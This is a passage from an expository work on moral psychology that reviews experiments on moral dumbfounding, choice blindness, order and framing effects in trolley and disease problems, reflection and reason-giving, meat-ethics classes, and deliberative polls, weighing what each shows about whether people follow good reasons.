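The stricter tests have problems too. People may be moved by a reason and not think to write it down. Hardly anyone believes that all risky activity is wrong, and a person can approve of boxing and still think that siblings should not risk their relationship for one night's fun. In the second study, only one participant in 111 met all three requirements for the harm principle. Harm may explain almost nobody's judgment, or the principle may have been too crude. McHugh and his co-authors acknowledge that people may hold narrower principles about harm. Their key question also begins by stating that the siblings' behaviour harmed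 no one, and a similar statement had led Royzman's students to withdraw reasons they still believed.

The two groups disagree more in their conclusions than in their counts. Under Royzman's rule, nine people in the largest study were dumbfounded, which is 11% of the 84 who remained but only about 2% of all 502. The second figure is close to Royzman's one student in 53. Royzman's count, however, was four until the follow-up interviews reduced it to one. McHugh's group objects that these interviews pressured students to appear consistent, and if so, social pressure can hide dumbfounding as well as produce it.

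### One student under four rules

A hypothetical student, Clara, hears the story and says it was not OK, because Julie and Mark will never be comfortable with each other again. The interviewer reminds her that they felt closer afterwards and that no harm has occurred or will occur. Clara still says it was not OK. When asked for another reason, she admits she can't give one but says it's just wrong.

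In a questionnaire afterwards, she answers that she cannot really believe the relationship would be unaffected. She agrees that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone is harmed, and she sees nothing wrong with boxing or other risky sports.

Clara is dumbfounded by the standard of the original interviews, because she kept her judgment after losing her argument and admitted that she had no other argument. Royzman and colleagues would say that she is not, because she still believes the act was harmful. She is also not dumbfounded under the first of McHugh's stricter rules, since she both mentioned harm and endorsed it. But she is dumbfounded if the test of consistency is added. She accepts the risk of harm in boxing, so harm no longer counts as the basis of her judgment, and her admission that she has no reason counts as dumbfounding.

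Nothing about Clara changed between the third rule and the fourth. To settle her case, we would need to know whether she would have approved of the act if she had believed it was harmless. The interviewer tried to find out by telling her to assume it was harmless, but she could not believe it.

### Distraction and non-Western samples

To study the link between reasons and judgments, a follow-up to the original interviews made reasons harder to find by giving half the participants a second task that took up part of their attention. *Moral Dumbfounding* quotes a later passage in which Haidt and Björklund wrote that this increased dumbfounding without changing people's judgments. They did not report the experiment in their 2000 manuscript.

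McHugh and co-authors later ran four experiments, and distraction made people less able to give reasons in only two of them. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) reports a much larger test, with 1,686 participants and a prediction registered in advance. Distraction reduced reason-giving and increased dumbfounding. Finding a reason therefore takes effort, but this does not show that people made the judgment without one, because they may also need attention to recall and express a reason they already have.

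Until recently, all the participants in published dumbfounding studies came from Western countries. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the computer task to students in China, Indian graduates, and a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Among those who saw four stories, 50% of the Chinese participants, 49% of the Indians and 39% of the mixed group gave the dumbfounded answer at least once. The participants were educated, and the Indian and mixed groups answered in English, so the results may not hold for their countries as a whole.

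Stories that weren't about taboos also stumped people. In the Indian sample, 18% gave the dumbfounded answer for incest, but 26% did for a story in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five people. This is odd because anyone who condemns the push has the obvious reason that it kills the man. Some participants who chose "I can't think of a reason" may have had a reason but no answer to the counterargument about saving five lives. If so, the measure overstates how many people have no reason for their judgment.

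In some cases the interviewer may be rebutting the wrong reasons. The anthropologists Astuti and Bloch found that people they knew in Madagascar expected incest to bring disasters such as failed crops and overturned canoes, but could not fully explain why. Astuti and Bloch think these people were picturing a society in which incest was allowed and no rule of kinship was secure. American students may have had something similar in mind, and if so, details about Julie and Mark would not have addressed their concern. Astuti and Bloch did not test this on students. *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar*, a reply to their article, doubts that a perceived threat to the social order is needed to explain why the Malagasy were stumped. Henderson (2024), in *Impact of Religiosity on Moral Dumbfounding*, raises the related concern that earlier experiments did not allow for reasons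 based on purity or respect, which more religious cultures tend to emphasise.

### Dumbfounding and robustness

Dumbfounding concerns whether people can access their reasons, not how easily someone else can change their judgments. In most of these studies, people's judgments barely changed. In the largest study of the siblings, the share of people who condemned them fell only from 76% to 71% after the counterarguments. Royzman's interviewer changed what students said about their reasons, but no student changed their verdict. Someone could have got most of these students to concede that they had no case, but not to approve of the act.

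This stability satisfies the first half of robustness, at least against hostile questioning. None of these experiments tested whether flattery or different wording would have changed more judgments. The second half, responding to relevant reasons, depends on whether the counterargument was a good one given what the person believed. Clara did not believe that the siblings would be unharmed, so she had no reason to change her mind when the interviewer said they would be. A student who did believe it, and who thought that only harm could make the act wrong, had an excellent reason to change her mind. If she kept her judgment anyway, it was stable, but she had failed to respond to a relevant reason.

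Some moral judgments did respond to argument. The mixed group in *Just wrong?* read about a man who promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week and then doesn't. About 30% judged this wrong before the counterarguments, and 19% did afterwards. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests why taboos might be different. People learn that incest is wrong from others who express disgust and change the subject, so they get little practice discussing why. They have more chances to discuss when it is acceptable to break a promise.

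The interviews have mixed implications for Millière's claim that deliberation protects people. A person who cannot say what makes an act wrong will struggle to weigh that wrong against a competing duty, as his account requires. But being unable to explain a rule can also protect people. An employee who knows that she must never give out a password, but cannot say why, is safe from a con man who argues better than she does, although she would also refuse a colleague who needed it in a real emergency. Being able to give reasons doesn't prove that a judgment rests on them either, since people in choice blindness experiments fluently defend moral answers that they never gave.

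## Experiments that switch answers, order and wording

The dumbfounding interviews could not show whether the reasons students gave had produced their judgments. In choice blindness experiments, researchers avoid this problem by secretly switching a person's recorded answer and asking for an explanation. Any reason the person gives for the switched answer cannot have led to the original one. In other experiments, researchers vary the order of two cases or the wording of an outcome and measure how much people's judgments change.

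### A survey that reverses its own statements

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to fill in a survey. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, for example that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, for example that governments should not be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

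The two-page survey came on a clipboard. On the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper showed some of the statements and hid reversed versions printed underneath. When participants folded this page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue. When they turned back to the first page, they saw the reversed statements beside their original ratings. Someone who had marked 8 for forbidding surveillance would now see an 8 beside a statement that governments should be allowed to carry it out.

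The experimenter asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter also put each rating into words ("so you do agree that..."). Participants could change any answer, and the experimenter had told them there was no time limit and nobody would judge their opinions. Afterwards the experimenter revealed the trick and asked participants whether they had suspected anything. If they said a statement had felt wrong and could point to it, the researchers counted that as a correction too.

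Even on this generous count, participants corrected only 47% of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Those who noticed usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Many of the opinions were far from neutral. The average unnoticed reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed 31% of the reversals even when they had marked 1 or 9. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

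Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement.

Participants' explanations of switched answers are the most direct evidence of post-hoc rationalization. Suppose the participant who wanted to forbid surveillance explains the switched answer by saying that the police need to read terrorists' emails. That cannot be why the participant marked 8, because the participant marked it to oppose surveillance. Royzman's and McHugh's groups had to argue over which of a student's reasons was the real one, but in this experiment the researchers know that the stated reason was not the real one.

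These results don't show that people also make up their reasons when nobody has switched their answers. The participant may have had a good reason for opposing surveillance, known the arguments on both sides, and offered the ones that fitted the switched answer. Earlier choice blindness studies found no differences in meaning or emotional content between explanations of real and switched answers. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that a judgment rests on the reasons given, but explanations that sound alike can still have different origins.

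The result is also hard to reconcile with Haidt's view that moral judgments come from gut feelings. If participants had felt strongly that surveillance was wrong, a statement in favour of it should have felt wrong too. Hall and colleagues make this point and suggest that argument matters more to moral judgment than theories based on feeling allow.

One objection is that many survey answers are not firm attitudes. A person stopped in a park may mark 7 on a question they have hardly considered, and dropping a barely held view isn't much of a failure. Hall and colleagues reply that this would mean half the Swedish population had no real opinion on the most visible moral issues of the day, and would discredit a great deal of survey research. Both conclusions could be true, however unwelcome. A better reply is that people also missed reversals of answers at the ends of the scale, though some people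 mark a 9 casually. Politically active participants noticed more reversals on the spot when the statements concerned current issues than when they were abstract principles, which suggests that involvement with a particular issue gives some protection.

### Whether the switched view lasts

Hall and colleagues revealed the trick straight away, so they could not tell whether any change of opinion lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. They asked 140 people at Lund University to rate political statements on a tablet, including one about whether the state should take over running schools from local councils. The software then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read their answers back, while the others also had to explain them.

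Participants corrected 48% of the switches. A few minutes later they rated the same statements again on paper. When they had accepted a switch, 73% of their new answers were on the switched side of the scale, and a week later 41% still were. By comparison, only about 12% of unswitched answers crossed the midline in that week.

Explaining a switched answer seemed to make it more convincing. Among people who accepted a switch, those who had explained their answers moved about 10 points further on the 100-point scale than those who had only read them back. But the people who explained their answers also corrected slightly more switches (53% against 44%, a difference that could be chance), so the switches they accepted may have concerned weaker opinions, which would make the comparison unfair. Across all the switched answers, noticed or not, the two groups did not differ significantly. Being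 asked for reasons may therefore help some people notice the switch while leading others to persuade themselves of the new answer. A second experiment with 232 people repeated the main findings, and participants who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking corrected more switches.

Later work has found choice blindness outside Sweden. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), researchers gave Democrats and Republicans false feedback about their survey answers, which made them see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for a moment. Both parties' voters were equally susceptible. The effects do not always last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* tested Singaporeans on the attractiveness of faces and found that the switches had no detectable effect on ratings two weeks later.

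Few manipulators can alter a form someone has just filled in, but many can misreport what a person said. The brother in the care home example could tell his sister, "In the spring you thought a home would be best for Dad." She would have less reason to believe him than participants had to believe their own marks on a page, but if she did, she might start to supply arguments for a home herself.

### The order of two cases

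Philosophers have long used two versions of the trolley problem to test moral principles. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Most people think it is wrong to push the man, but many accept flipping the switch.

The order in which people read the cases affects their judgments. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that people who read Push first tend to condemn both cases, while people who read Switch first tend to accept Switch but still condemn Push. Order therefore influences judgments of Switch more than judgments of Push, and it affects whether people treat the two cases as morally equivalent.

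Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, even though philosophers know these cases and think about them for a living. The groups also showed similar order effects in cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who kills someone and another who happens not to, and in cases that compare causing harm with allowing it.

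The follow-up study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy, almost all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read Switch and either Push or a variant called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. They rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

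When participants read Push first, 45% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 24% when they read Switch first. The difference is 21 percentage points, so at least 21% of these people would have given a different answer about whether the cases are equivalent if they had read them in the other order. The study cannot show how much of the difference comes from Push-first raising the share of equal ratings and how much from Switch-first lowering it, because one of the cases always had to come first.

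Order changed the average rating of Switch more than that of Push. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, moving from slightly good to slightly bad. Push averaged 5.5 and 5.2, so participants on average thought it was bad in either order.

### Lives saved and lives lost

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same options differently. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) traces the term to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Schwitzgebel and Cushman adapted Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem for their second study.

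In their version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Programme A will save 200 of them for certain. Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes described by the number of deaths, so they read that 600 people would die under Programme A. The researchers also used a scenario about a nuclear accident with the same structure and combined the results.

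The wording had a much larger effect than the order of the trolley cases. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the description mentioned deaths, but only 32% did when it mentioned lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Participants then read about the other disaster with the opposite wording, and their choices were closer to an even split, perhaps because some tried to be consistent with their first answer.

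One defence of the participants is that they read the two descriptions differently. David Mandel has suggested that, in the original problem about 600 people, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, it makes sense to prefer the certain option when told how many will be saved and the gamble when told how many will die. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second problem as in the first. They also think people who know the disease problem would have understood that the numbers were exact.

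### Time to think, familiarity and expertise

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to give deliberation a good chance of success. They asked half the participants to consider arguments for and against each action and how they would respond to a different description of the case. These participants also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, twice the other group's.

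The extra thought changed some judgments. In the reflective group, 39% rated the two trolley cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But the extra thought did not reduce the effect of order, or of describing outcomes as deaths or as lives saved.

This comes close to the fair test of Millière's claim described earlier, and the result counts against the claim. But the test is only moderate, because the comparison group was under no time pressure and a minute and a half is not long to spend on a hard moral question. Participants also did not write down their reasoning, so there is no record of how seriously they considered other descriptions of the case.

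Expertise did not reduce order effects either. Of the philosophers, 77% said they already knew about trolley problems and the principle most often used to explain them, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them, and 20% claimed expertise on them. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than other philosophers. The swing was 30 points among professors who specialised in ethics and 10 points among the remaining philosophers. But this comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that expertise makes people more susceptible to order effects.

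Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible than college students to framing in the disease problem. Millière considers officials who handle national security secrets remarkably hard to manipulate. They may well be good at spotting a spy's approach, but the study suggests that this kind of training does not protect people against the effects of wording.

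The researchers were surprised by their results. They still doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem, would judge the cases differently if they were presented in a different order. But they found no level of expertise at which the effects became smaller.

### Principles that follow the cases

A philosopher might give inconsistent answers about two odd cases and still hold firm principles. To test this, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants in both studies about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means to a good outcome is worse than causing a death as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why flipping the switch is better than pushing the man, since the death on the side track does nothing to save the five.

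Participants in the 2012 study all read the same cases, in different orders, before they judged the doctrine. Of the philosophers who read Switch before Push, 62% endorsed it, against 46% of those who read Push first. The researchers also varied the order of a pair of cases about moral luck. When the order of both pairs encouraged people to see a difference between the cases, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when the order of both encouraged them to see none. For philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

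Order had no such effect on non-philosophers' answers. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them did not notice the connection between the doctrine and the cases. Philosophers did notice it, and some seem to have chosen the principle that fitted the verdicts they had just given. On this reading, their training made them better at rationalizing, as Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts for people who reason alone.

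The finding did not replicate in the 2015 study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. However, that study left out the moral luck cases and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers were in the condition most like the original, too few to rule out an effect as large as the first one. A different result did point towards rationalization. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that it was morally better to harm someone face to face than from a distance, compared with 22% of those who had read Push.

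The table compares the swings in the two studies.

| Judgment | Group | Pushed towards it | Pushed away from it | Swing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch are equivalent (2015) | All participants | 45% | 24% | 21 |
| Drop and Switch are equivalent (2015) | All participants | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| The two trolley cases are equivalent (2015) | Ethics specialists | 56% | 26% | 30 |
| The risky programme is better (2015) | Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 |
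| The risky programme is better (2015) | Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 |
| The doctrine is right, one pair of cases varied (2012) | Philosophers | 62% | 46% | 16 |
| The doctrine is right, two pairs varied (2012) | Philosophers | 70% | 28% | 42 |
| The doctrine is right (2015) | Philosophers | 59% | 62% | −3 |

### Whether order is really irrelevant

These results count against human judgment only if the order of the cases is irrelevant to the right answer. Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed in 2014 that reading one case can draw attention to part of the causal structure of another. *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, points out that if they are right, comparing the cases may have helped people find a morally relevant difference. For example, Push might make readers think about the victim as a person and then notice the man on the side track in Switch,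 whom they would otherwise have overlooked.

If people are learning from the comparison, those who read the cases in different orders should agree once they have read both. In the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood distinguish judgments collected before participants have seen every case, which may reflect learning, from judgments collected afterward. Most of the evidence on order comes from the first kind. The question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect belongs to the second, and it showed a large order effect in 2012 but none in 2015. So the evidence for order effects is weakest where learning cannot explain them. Schwitzgebel has replied that professional philosophers already knew cases like these and had little to learn from rereading them. That is plausible, although a familiar case can still remind someone of a point they had forgotten.

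*Moral preference reversals* describes six studies with 719 participants in total. When people rated two actions separately, they thought it was worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When they saw both actions together, they thought the indirect killing was worse. A manipulator could exploit this by choosing how to present the options. But the change may also reflect better reasoning, because the number of lives saved is easier to judge when there is another number to compare it to.

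The learning defence does not apply to the disease problem, because participants showed the full effect in the first problem they read, before they had anything to compare it with.

### Whether the philosophers were using their expertise

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, another critique in *Synthese*, Rini finds it strange that philosophers showed these effects at all. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should be able to remember their opinion and repeat it in whatever order the cases come, even if irrelevant factors influenced that opinion when they first formed it. Rini therefore suspects that the philosophers whose answers shifted had only fleeting or uncertain reactions. Moral theorists try to build on what John Rawls called considered judgments, which are confident and stable over time. On this view, philosophers may be better at deciding which intuitions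 to trust even if their own intuitions are no better than anyone else's.

*Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"* objects that Rini gives no evidence for the empirical assumptions behind this argument. The 2015 study also tested part of the argument by asking philosophers whether their opinions had been stable, and those who said yes were just as susceptible. This evidence is only partial, since philosophers may not like to admit that their professional opinions are unstable. But if philosophers cannot tell which of their judgments are stable, they will find it hard to rely only on those.

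In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and lay people on five framing effects in a preregistered experiment. In one scenario, Carl can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers but towards a fisherman. Everyone read the same story, but some were asked whether Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", while for others the question ended with the fisherman being killed.

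Across all five scenarios, framing influenced both groups, and the effect was not significantly smaller in philosophers. The disease problem again produced the largest effect. In the shark scenario, the wording significantly influenced lay people but not philosophers, although Wiegmann has acknowledged that this result would not be significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. The study also did not confirm an earlier finding that philosophers judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have an advantage in some cases, but nobody can predict which ones without testing.

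### How many judgments change

A swing of 21 points could occur even if 79% of people would give the same answer in either order. Rini uses a similar calculation to argue that only 42% of philosophers, and 34% of those who specialise in ethics, were susceptible to the order effect on the Doctrine of the Double Effect. But a swing gives only the minimum share of people affected, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Partly for this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers should test the same people under both descriptions, as well as comparing separate groups.

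Counting only people who change their verdict can also miss part of the effect. In *Reliable but not home free*, Andow argues that framing's influence on the strength of a moral intuition matters even if framing rarely changes which intuition someone has. A juror who still believes a defendant acted wrongly, but feels less strongly about it after hearing the facts in a different order, might agree to a lighter sentence.

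Most of these experiments used wordings and orders that researchers expected to affect answers but had not optimised, so a campaigner might find stronger ones. But a campaigner would face people who can talk to others, check the facts and come back to the question later, which the participants could not do. The participants were also mostly judging imaginary strangers.

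## Experiments that make people reflect or discuss

In the order and framing experiments, people judged odd cases alone and fairly quickly. Other researchers have prompted participants to reflect, given them an argument to consider, or had them discuss an issue with others. This work includes the best evidence for deliberation, but a change of mind after reflection counts as such evidence only if better reasons caused it. The most direct check is to give some people a good argument and others a bad one, and see whether only the good one changes people's minds.

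### Puzzles before dilemmas

Paxton, Ungar and Greene published two experiments on reflection in 2012. The first used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Half the participants did the puzzles before judging three moral dilemmas, and half did them afterwards. In one dilemma, a submarine captain can save his crew only by shooting a dying sailor to conserve oxygen.

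The researchers expected the puzzles to make people question their first reaction against killing and give more weight to the lives saved. In *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, Pereira (2024) describes the original result and two attempts to repeat it, by Attie and Knobe in 2017 and by Fereday in 2019, then reports a third. The table shows people's average ratings of the killings, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

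| Study | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first |
|---|---|---|
| Paxton, Ungar and Greene | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Attie and Knobe | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Pereira | 2.74 | 2.96 |

Only the original difference was statistically significant, and barely so. Paxton and colleagues found the effect again in 2014 with a different dilemma, but that comparison included fewer than 20 people.

Even a reliable effect would not have shown that reflection improves moral judgment, because the answer to a puzzle about the price of a ball has no bearing on whether to shoot a sailor. The puzzles might have reminded people to check their first reaction, or just made them more inclined to do arithmetic. In *Not all who ponder count costs*, Byrd and Conway found that people who do well on arithmetic problems like these tend to favour maximising good outcomes, while people who do well on logic problems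 tend to favour both maximising good outcomes and following moral rules.

Anyone who counts greater acceptance of the killings as an improvement is also assuming that the captain should shoot. Rini and Bruni argue in *Archimedes in the lab* that this problem is widespread. They say scientific tests of good moral reasoning tend either to assume a controversial moral view or to run into unsettled debates about what rationality is.

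### A strong argument and a weak one

The second experiment was a much better test of whether people follow good reasons. In it, 142 people from a Harvard participant pool read about Julie and Mark, the siblings from the dumbfounding interviews, and then read one of two arguments that the pair had done nothing wrong.

Herec, Sýkora and colleagues reprint both arguments in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*. The strong one is that disgust at incest probably evolved because the children of close relatives were less likely to survive, and that disgust alone cannot justify condemning Julie and Mark, who avoided this danger by using two kinds of contraception. The weak one is that sex is the ultimate expression of love, so more sex between siblings would mean more love in the world.

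Half the participants could answer straight away, and the other half first had two minutes to think. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among those who had time to think. We would expect this result if deliberation helps people tell good arguments from bad ones.

The result did not replicate. Herec and colleagues repeated the experiment with 347 Czech and Slovak students, who rated the siblings' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Without extra time, the average rating was 2.52 after the strong argument and 2.37 after the weak one. With two minutes to think, the averages were 2.37 and 2.23. The strong argument's advantage was tiny in both cases, and the extra time did not increase it. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) adds a second replication with 717 students. This time the strong argument's advantage was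 statistically significant, though very small, and time to think again made no difference to it.

The Czech students may have held firmer views than the Harvard participants. They found the siblings' behaviour much less acceptable overall, and Herec and colleagues suggest they were less liberal. The strong argument may also have addressed the wrong objection. It was an argument against relying on disgust, but Royzman's students mostly doubted that the siblings' relationship would survive unharmed. A student with that worry could think hard about the argument for two minutes and reasonably keep the same view.

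Extra time also made little difference in other studies. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* compared 543 people who judged dilemmas under time pressure with 559 who had to wait before answering. The first group chose the option with the better overall outcome 48.6% of the time and the second group 45.3%, which was not a significant difference. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* also found no significant difference between hurried and delayed moral judgments, but its delayed group spent an average of only 49 seconds on the longer questions, against 21 seconds for the hurried group. These studies show that a little more time with the same information does not help much, as did the forced delay that failed to protect philosophers from order effects. Neither study tested a delay as long as a week.

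### Thinking about reasons before deciding

What people think about may matter more than how long they think. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, asked some participants to think of reasons to justify their answers to moral dilemmas and told them they would have to explain themselves at the end. Others followed their gut reactions.

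The researchers used the CNI model, which separates three influences on a person's answers: consequences, norms and a general preference for inaction. To do this, they wrote four versions of each dilemma. In a made-up example, a doctor could stop an infection from spreading by giving an infected patient a lethal injection. In one version the infection would kill many people, and in another it would only make them mildly ill. In the other two versions, a colleague is about to give the injection and the doctor can intervene to save the patient. The infection is deadly in one of these and mild in the other.

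Someone who cared only about norms against harm would never give the injection and would always stop the colleague. Someone who cared only about consequences would let the patient die when the infection was deadly but not when it was mild. Someone who preferred inaction would neither give the injection nor stop the colleague. People mix these patterns, and the model estimates the strength of each.

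Across three experiments with 917 people, thinking about reasons raised the score for norms from 0.56 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scores for consequences and inaction stayed the same. The table shows the share of actions participants accepted in each version, calculated from the pooled results.

| What the norm requires | Benefits of acting | Not asked for reasons | Asked for reasons |
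|---|---|---|---|
| Not acting | Greater than the costs | 41% | 39% |
| Not acting | Smaller than the costs | 15% | 13% |
| Acting | Greater than the costs | 83% | 85% |
| Acting | Smaller than the costs | 56% | 58% |

In all three of Ng and colleagues' experiments, participants who thought about reasons moved towards the norm, but only by about 2 points. This effect did not come from spending longer on the task. In the third experiment, everyone took about 27 or 28 seconds per dilemma, including a group told to think about their intuitions. That group was no more sensitive to norms than people who followed their gut reactions.

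These results count against a strong version of Haidt's theory. If people only invented reasons after reaching a verdict, asking them to think of reasons first should not have changed the verdict. The order seems to matter. Ng and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Stanley and others, in which people who decided before evaluating reasons rarely changed their decisions, even when the reasons opposed them. A manipulator would therefore do well to get people to commit to a decision before they consider the reasons.

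It is less clear whether participants followed better reasons. They expected to explain their answers, and people tend to approve more of someone who follows moral norms than of someone who calculates outcomes. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have moved towards answers that others would approve of. A future experiment could separate the two explanations by asking participants for their reasons but promising that nobody will see them. The researchers also didn't record what participants were thinking, so we don't know which reasons they considered or whether those reasons were good.

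### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

Laboratory studies of dilemmas cannot show whether arguments change what people do. In two studies at the University of California, Riverside, researchers looked at what students bought for lunch after a class on the ethics of eating meat.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) summarises a 2020 study by the same researchers and reports a second one. The first study involved 1,143 students in four philosophy classes. Half read a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed the article for 50 minutes in groups of about 20, and could also watch a short film in favour of vegetarianism. The other half studied the ethics of giving to charity.

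A few days later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also had records of 13,642 campus restaurant purchases by 495 of the students. Among those who had studied meat, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 28% to 25%, while the other group's share did not change.

The film or the teaching assistants who led the discussions, all of whom were vegetarians, might have caused this. In the second study, therefore, only about half of the discussion groups saw the film, and most of the assistants were not vegetarians. The study covered 730 students, and agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The rise was about the same with and without the film, and it also occurred among students whose assistants had said they ate meat.

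Purchase records were available for only 113 of these students. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of their purchases, while it stayed at about 30% for 226 students who had not taken the classes. Without the film, meat fell only from 30% to 25%, which was only just statistically significant. When the researchers counted only purchases of $4.99 or more, to focus on full meals, they could not detect an effect without the film. So the reading and discussion clearly changed opinions, but the evidence that they changed behaviour without the film is weaker.

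Students' opinions were also only loosely related to what they bought for lunch. After the class, students who agreed that eating meat is unethical bought it in 20% of their purchases, compared with 26% for those who did not agree. The change may not last, either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a separate study in which economics students learned about the effects of meat on climate and health. Their meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly their old level by the end of the academic year.

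The opinion changes are the best evidence so far that people respond to moral arguments. The students had days to think, a serious article to read and classmates to question it, and the researchers note that most philosophers who write about the topic agree with the article's conclusion. The teaching assistants presented both sides in discussion, but no group read an equally skilful article in defence of eating meat. If such an article had moved opinion just as far the other way, students would have been following whichever article their teacher chose rather than judging the arguments well.

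Schwitzgebel told Scientific American (*Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom*) that the team chose the topic partly because students' attitudes to meat are variable and unstable. The same class might do much less to change a firmly held view, such as students' view of incest.

### Mixed groups and like-minded groups

A discussion can move people by giving them arguments or by showing them what others think. At the end of each class in the second meat study, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. In one group, 1 of 19 students pledged, and in another, 11 of 14 did. One teaching assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think the students' influence on each other probably explains some of the variation between groups.

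Such influence can add to group polarization, in which like-minded groups drift towards more extreme views. Mercier and Sperber attribute this drift to one-sided arguments. Suppose six neighbours are all slightly opposed to a hostel for homeless people on their street, each for a different reason, such as noise, parking or the cost. After an evening discussing it, each of them has six reasons to oppose the hostel and has heard none in its favour. This can happen without anyone lying or reasoning badly, and someone who wants to stop the hostel could bring it about just by choosing whom to invite.

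Deliberative polls try to prevent this. Jim Fishkin of Stanford University developed the method in the 1980s, and organisers have since run more than 150 of these polls in 50 countries. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, describe how one works:

1. The organisers select a random sample of citizens, so that people with different views take part.
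2. Participants rate policy proposals from 0 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly in favour). One proposal might be to raise the federal minimum wage to $20 an hour.
3. They receive briefing materials that present the issue in a balanced way.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree with them.
5. They put questions to a panel of experts.
6. They rate the same proposals again.

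Discussion can bring people's views closer together. In the polls on American policy that Kroner Dale and colleagues used, differences between Democrats and Republicans shrank after discussion, and participants' ratings became less spread out.

This is consistent with the evidence on group polarization, because the neighbours and the poll participants hear very different arguments. If a deliberative poll considered the hostel, some people in each small group would probably support it, and the briefing would include arguments that none of the six neighbours had thought of.

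Convergence doesn't prove that people reasoned well, however. They may move closer together because they have learned from each other or because they don't like to disagree face to face. A poll also combines a briefing, mixed groups and experts, so its before-and-after ratings can't show which of these made the difference.

### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

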